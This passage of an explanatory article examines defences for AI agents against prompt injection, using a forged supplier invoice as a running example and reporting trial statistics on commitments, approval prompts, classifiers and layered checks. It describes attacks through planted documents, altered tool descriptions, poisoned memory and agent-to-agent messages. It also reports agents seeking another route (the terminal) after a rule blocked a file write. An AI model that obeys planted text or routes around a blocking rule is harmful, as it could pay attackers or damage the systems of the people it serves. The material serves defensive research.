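The software has to write every order in a standard form, because "18400" and "18,400.00" would produce different hashes for the same amount. Each approval should also work only once, or the agent could submit the correct order twice and pay the supplier double.

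Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing to an amount and a recipient before an agent reads an invoice. The timing is essential because, in the original example, the assistant has already read the PDF when the clerk queues the payment. If the software then hashed a payment order based on the assistant's summary, the commitment would protect the attacker's account number from later correction.

This also limits where a commitment is useful. If the exact order already exists, the agent has little left to do except check the delivery, choose a payment date and submit the order. In Sambrook and Sovio's example, a commitment is possible when a developer has reviewed a code change and asks an agent to apply it exactly. If the developer instead asks the agent to fix a bug, there is nothing to hash until the agent has written the fix.

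A person can also approve a group of future actions by fixing some details and setting limits on the rest, as in Kodathala and colleagues' design. The treasurer might fix the supplier's account and allow up to five payments of at most €20,000 each before the end of the month. Planted text could still inflate a payment within that limit, but it couldn't send the money to another account.

### What the 144 trials measured

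Sambrook and Sovio tested three models on three signing tasks with four attacks, and ran each combination four times. Attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials (18.1%) without the full system and in none with it.

| Attack | Without the full system | With it | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Payload commitment |
| Sign another document before starting the task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | Payload commitment |
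| Reveal the key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | The hardware, which leaves no key file to read |

The 18.1% combines attempts to reveal the key, in which the unprotected agent had access to an ordinary key file, with other trials in which it used the hardware keystore. It also isn't an estimate for a typical agent, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model that had resisted 47 of 48 attacks. The zero for substituted documents follows from how hashes work, so those trials mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly. The system didn't block any of the 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

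Another test, without a commitment, used altered tool descriptions to redirect the signature. With the protections off, this worked in 26 of 30 trials on one model and all 30 on another. It never worked when the system required a person's approval, but nobody was there to answer, so each request timed out and counted as a refusal. The tests therefore show that the system doesn't sign without an answer, but not what a person would have decided. The judging model had approved every signing request.

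In further tests, the judging model was the only protection. It blocked a crude substitution in all 60 trials, but it blocked none of the 60 trials of a more plausible one, and those attacks succeeded about as often as they had without it. Sambrook and Sovio keep the model because it can save people from reviewing obvious attacks, but they don't rely on it for security. They conclude that the less an operator can set in advance, the more the protection depends on a person. Their prototype doesn't limit how often it requests that person's approval.

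### How closely people read permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

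The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check. Still, an approval step that stops one dangerous command in seven is weak protection, and developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to make it strong.

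Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers most of these rules nearly as broad as allowing everything. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had set the agent to approve its actions automatically.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

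*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved these seven 40.3% of the time. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time and a public post about the user's trip 21% of the time.

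Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on every action.

Yan's study involved no attacker, the descriptions were accurate and in plain language, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless. Approvers would probably do worse against an attacker who disguised a harmful action as part of the task.

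In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an agent's action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. These concerns seem to differ from what most permission prompts cover. How closely practitioners watched an agent also depended on their trust in it, the time they had and how tired they were.

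### When a model approves instead

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In August 2026, the company made it the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers. The check uses a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers withheld the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction could mislead it.

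In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The invoice would be difficult for this kind of classifier. The clerk's message contains the attacker's account number and the agent's tool call pays that account, so the two would look consistent. The classifier would need to check the account number against the supplier register, which a simple rule could also do.

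Anthropic's engineers also run the check when one agent delegates work to another, while the first agent's instruction can still be compared with what the user asked for. In the invoice example, a check at the handoff would have to compare the summary with the page or the register.

### Fewer gates, a second approver and delays

The manufacturer could use a rule to release any payment that goes to a registered account and matches a purchase order, and have the treasurer decide on new or changed accounts. That might leave the treasurer a handful of decisions a month, each worth several minutes of attention. Other irreversible actions, such as publishing a package or deleting a backup, would also justify requiring approval.

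This makes the rule more important, because nobody reviews the payments it releases. Kodathala and colleagues stress that an approval can't stop an action the policy already allows. Any spending limit in the rule should apply to the total, since an attacker might otherwise split a large payment into several small ones.

A compromised agent could also flood the approval gate with requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtimes, and none of them limited such floods within a run. Their own system does limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

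A second approver would help most by checking something the first did not. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%, but they would probably miss many of the same ones. Anthropic's figures show this kind of overlap between people and the classifier. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

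In the invoice example, two people who read the same summary would probably both approve the attacker's account. It would be better for the clerk to compare the invoice with the purchase order while a colleague compares the account number with the register. Requiring two approvers also makes a stolen login less useful. The attacker needed only one maintainer's compromised account to publish the malicious Red Hat packages.

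Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it. The invoice isn't due until 30 November, so the manufacturer could hold the order for two days and notify its purchasing department of the changed account. A registry such as npm could hold each new release for an hour while scanners inspect it. StepSecurity warned about the unauthorised Cline release soon enough that an hour's hold might have let Cline withdraw it before anyone installed it.

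### Confirmation through a separate channel

An agent that controls the chat where it asks for approval may also be able to supply the answer. Even an honest agent can ask the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues describe two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test of agents by researchers playing attackers. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email purportedly from their owner, but tried to verify it by asking the account that might have been compromised. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the answer came from the non-owner who had requested the reset.

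Out-of-band confirmation uses a channel that the agent can't write to. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, a separate computer receives the proposed action, stores it, and builds the approval card. The owner approves on a phone, which signs a hash of the action with a passkey (a signing key stored on the device). The separate computer then carries out exactly the stored action. In tests with a simulated approver that compared the card with the task, misleading descriptions succeeded 3% of the time, down from 54% when the agent wrote the card.

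The improvement came from the trusted card. In these experiments, the phone added nothing measurable over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, though it should help if an attacker takes over that computer. The signature also gives outsiders a record they can verify. Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten runtimes. But the passkey signs the hash without displaying the action, so the owner still relies on the page that shows the card.

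To confirm a changed bank account, the clerk should call the supplier on a phone number the manufacturer already had on file and ask the supplier to read out its account number. The attacker controls the supplier's mailbox and could answer an email, and a phone number on the altered invoice could be false too.

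## How much protection do the layers give together?

The manufacturer could choose a model that resists prompt injection for its assistant, limit what the payments agent's credential allows, take account numbers from the supplier register and have the treasurer approve new accounts. Each measure would stop some attacks, and how well they work together depends on whether they stop different ones.

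### Multiplying along the chain

The invoice attack succeeds only if the assistant puts the false account number in the summary (A), the agent copies it into the payment order (B), the payment system signs the order (C) and the bank pays (D). The probability of all four is

P(success) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C).

The vertical bar means "given that". P(B | A), for example, is the share of false summaries that lead to a false order, so a tester has to measure it on false summaries.

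Suppose 2% of altered invoices produce a false summary. In the original example, the attack passes every later check, so its chance of making each of the other three crossings is close to 1 and the overall success rate stays at about 2%. Only the first of the four crossings offers any protection. If the manufacturer adds a rule that stops 95% of the false orders, the overall rate falls to 0.1%.

Published rates rarely fit this formula. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, poisoned documents succeeded 48% of the time and attacks through messages between agents 31%. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, but we can't treat that as the chance that an attack gets from a document through one agent to the next. The 31% is an average over four kinds of message attack, each with its own texts and each starting from an agent that the attacker already controls. Nobody measured how often the attacks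 that had fooled the document reader went on to fool the next agent. The combined rate could be anywhere from zero, if the first agent's summary always left out the planted text, to 48%, if the text always survived the handoff and worked again. The two figures may also describe different models, because Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among three models for each route.

### Nine hundred attacks, layer by layer

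In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) followed the same attacks from one layer to the next, so the rates for each layer can be multiplied. Each attack came from another agent over A2A, a protocol agents use to send each other tasks. The attack tried to make the target agent install a program that would give the attacker access to decoy files. Han tested three versions of the attack on three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five Chinese models, and repeated every combination 20 times. Software between the agent and the model recorded all their traffic, so Han could tell whether the model refused an attack or the agent's own rules blocked it.

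| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started the harmful part, then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went through with it, but the agent's rules blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model at least started the harmful part in 449 of the 900 attacks, and went through with it in 325 of those 449. The agent's rules failed to stop 243 of the 325. Multiplying the three rates gives

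449/900 × 325/449 × 243/325 = 49.9% × 72.4% × 74.8% = 27.0%.

The agent's rules stopped a quarter of the attacks that reached them. They look weaker in the table because it gives the share of all attacks they stopped, which is 9.1%.

Testing only the models' refusals would make Claude Code look safer than OpenClaw, although more attacks succeeded in Claude Code. The models refused less often in OpenClaw (35% against 46%), yet fewer attacks succeeded there (24% against 45%). In one combination with OpenClaw, the model never refused, but no attack succeeded.

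The 27% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Han tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, and the targets accepted tasks from any agent that could log in. Claude Code also ran on other companies' models instead of Claude.

Han's results also show that one layer can change how often another stops attacks. Hermes did best, with 12% of attacks succeeding, and Han traced much of this to the untrusted-sender warning that Hermes attaches to A2A messages. In a combination that Han chose because the agents differed so much, none of 20 attacks succeeded with the warning, compared with 12 of 20 when a neutral notice replaced it. The agent's software adds the warning, but it works by making the model refuse, so a test of the model alone would miss the effect.

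Han found the same pattern for tools and memory. Adding a warning cut successful attacks through a malicious tool from 19 of 20 to none, and attacks that relied on a planted memory from 7 of 20 to none. But these attacks did not adapt to the warning, and adaptive attacks had beaten similar markings over 95% of the time in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

When an agent's rule blocked a harmful step, the model often tried to get the same result another way. For instance, it tried the terminal after Hermes blocked a file write. In those cases, the rule protects the machine only if it covers every route to that result.

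### Four defences in the six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, first separately and then together. They signed the messages between agents and recorded each message's origin, screened the text entering and leaving every agent, limited each agent's tools to its role, and monitored the agents' communication for unusual patterns.

If the defences worked independently, each would remove the same share of attacks whether or not the others were present. For attacks through the orchestrator, the success rate was 28% without the defences and 18%, 22%, 16% and 4.5% with each one alone. The prediction for all four together is therefore

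28% × (18/28) × (22/28) × (16/28) × (4.5/28) ≈ 1.3%.

The table repeats this calculation for the other categories and compares the predictions with Paul and Nandy's measurements.

| Where the attack enters | No added defence | Best single defence | All four, predicted | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 8.4% (screening) | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% (screening) | 6.6% | 4.6% |
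| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The combination did worse than predicted against orchestrator attacks and better against the rest. But each difference is only about two to four attacks out of 150 or 200, so the experiment is too small to show whether the defences are independent. One defence provides most of the protection in each category, but which one varies. Combining them helps here mainly because they cover different routes. Message signing, for example, did nothing against poisoned tool outputs.

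Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the categories by number of routes reproduces the 31.2% but gives 3.2% for the combined defences, so the 4.2% may be an error or come from a different weighting. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the screening had a false positive rate of 2.3%.

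Signing messages would not help in the invoice example, where the assistant would put a genuine signature on its own false summary.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can produce a high risk when an attacker tries many times. If each document has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* documents succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per document, this comes to about 63% over 100 documents.

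Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same file to 100 companies that use the same assistant, it might work on nearly all of them or on none. This changes the chance of at least one success, but at a 1% success rate the expected number is still one in 100. Resending an identical message can also work, since Han found that a model given the same context sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

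### No deletions in 1,800 trials

Leong tested two checks together. One kept memory records without a valid authentication code away from the model, and the other blocked any deletion that lacked a valid token. Leong tried three attack routes on each of four models, running 150 trials of each of the 12 combinations. No trial ended in a deletion. For each combination, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is 0% to 2.5%.

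If the true success rate were 2.5%, all 150 attacks would still fail about 2% of the time, since 0.975¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.022. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 150 trials can't establish that. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,800 trials without a success.

A large number of trials can also make a result look more precise than it is. In a separate experiment, Leong replaced unsigned content with a notice before the model saw it, and none of the 10,245 responses carried out the attack. Those responses came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario. Counting each combination once gives an upper bound of 4.0% on the attack's success rate, compared with 0.03% if all the responses were independent.

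For checks like these, sampling error matters less than the choice of attacks. Software that compares authentication codes rejects every forged record unless it has a bug, and a bug can let the same attack through every time. An earlier version of Leong's deletion check looked only at the written file path. It would have allowed all 34 attempted deletions through a link that led out of the permitted folder. An improved version followed the link before deciding and blocked all 34.

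The zeros for the combined defence also apply only to unsigned or forged material. In Leong's experiment, described earlier, a legitimate component authenticated the attacker's text, and an agent with a valid token often made the deletion. The invoice attack is the same kind of attack, because the false number reaches the agent through the manufacturer's own assistant and clerk.

### What happens to legitimate work

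A defence can achieve a zero attack success rate by blocking nearly everything. In tests by Hegelich and colleagues, a small language model acting as a judge blocked every attack, but it also blocked 98.3% of legitimate coding steps.

Leong's combined defence did much better, allowing 99.3% to 100% of legitimate actions, depending on the model. An action counted if the model called the deletion tool with a valid token and the simulated system carried out the call. The figure doesn't measure whether the agent finished the whole task correctly. The token also existed before the trial began, so the figure doesn't include the work of deciding which deletions to allow, or the mistakes people might make. For the manufacturer, that decision is the difficult part, because someone has to judge whether a new bank account is genuine.

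The figure was lower in a later test on real files, where at least one legitimate deletion occurred in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the shortfall came from a limit on output length that cut off one model's replies. With a higher limit, the count rose to 144, but the deletions that an attacker induced through an authenticated record also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42. If the checks can't distinguish an attacker's requests from legitimate ones, a model that carries out more requests will also carry out more of the attacker's.

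### Shared causes of failure

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate *q* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, 5.5% get through, which is more than five times the figure for independent checks.

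A forged record that fools a model acting as an agent may well fool the same model acting as a judge, so their misses are likely to be correlated. In Safin and colleagues' pipeline, the extra model call removed forged approvals, but it used the same model and settings as the Validator it was meant to help, so a subtler forgery might get past both. For security, Safin and colleagues rely on the separate policy check, which never reads the retrieved document and so can't be misled by it.

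Choosing a different model as judge may help, but not if both models see only the same false summary.

Credentials can also link checks that look separate. Suppose one token lets the payments agent both submit payments and edit the supplier register. Planted text could then make the agent change the register and submit a payment that matches it. Cline had a similar weakness because the token for its nightly builds could also publish production versions.

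One person can also cause several layers to fail together. If the same clerk submits the summary, updates the register from it and approves the payment, an attacker who misleads the clerk once defeats all three steps. A person who approves every request in the company is a further risk, because that person's fatigue affects all the approvals at once.

### Testing the whole chain

AgentDojo tests whether an agent that reads planted text in a tool's output carries out the attacker's goal. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and Han describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It covers the step from document to model and the action that follows, but not a handoff from an assistant to a separate agent, a signature on the result, or a receiver's decision to accept it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to divide AgentDojo's tasks among several agents to test handoffs. Sambrook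 and Sovio's experiments with hardware keys did include signing, but covered only the steps from the agent to the signature.

An end-to-end test of the invoice example would use a copy of the manufacturer's system with test keys and a simulated bank. Each altered invoice would contain a different account number so testers could trace it through the logs. The results in this table are invented to show how the records would work.

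| Crossing | What the test logs | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Document to assistant | Whether the hidden text reached the model | 900 of 1,000 |
| Document to assistant | Whether the summary contains the false account number | 18 of 900 |
| Assistant to agent | Whether the agent puts that number in an order | 17 of 18 |
| Agent to signed artefact | Whether the payment system signs the order | 17 of 17 |
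| Signed artefact to receiver | Whether the bank accepts the order | 17 of 17 |

The overall success rate is 1.7%. Almost all the protection comes from the assistant, and the last two crossings stopped no attacks. But with only 17 cases, the payment system's true signing rate could be as low as about 82%. Testers could get a better estimate by giving the agent more false summaries that the assistant wrote. Summaries written by the testers might be easier or harder to detect, which would bring back the problem with multiplying 48% by 31%.

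Safin and colleagues log separately whether an attack gets past the reviewing agent and whether an unsafe action follows. With the policy check on, their memory attack got past the reviewer 100% of the time and led to an unsafe action 0% of the time. A company that logged only the final action wouldn't know that its reviewer had failed every time and that only the policy check was preventing the damage.

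The test also needs unaltered invoices and genuine changes of bank account, to show that the system handles legitimate requests correctly. In one of Leong's set-ups, Llama 3.3 carried out none of 100 malicious deletions, but it also carried out none of 100 authorised ones, apparently because the conversation ended before the point where the model would have acted. After Leong added a user message telling the model to proceed, it carried out all 50 authorised deletions in a further run. Without the authorised cases, the absence of malicious deletions would have looked like resistance to the attack.

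Logging whether each attack reaches its target prevents a similar mistake. In one of Leong's test collections, 440 of the 473 attacks on the deletion checks never reached them but still counted as blocked.

Testers should also define success before they start. In another of Leong's experiments, the average success rate over the same 14,294 trials was 1.21% counting only deletions that named the protected folder, 12.9% also counting deletions of a folder that contained it, and 20.2% counting any deletion. For the invoice, the testers would have to decide whether the attack succeeds if the bank holds the order for questioning, or if the manufacturer later recovers the payment.
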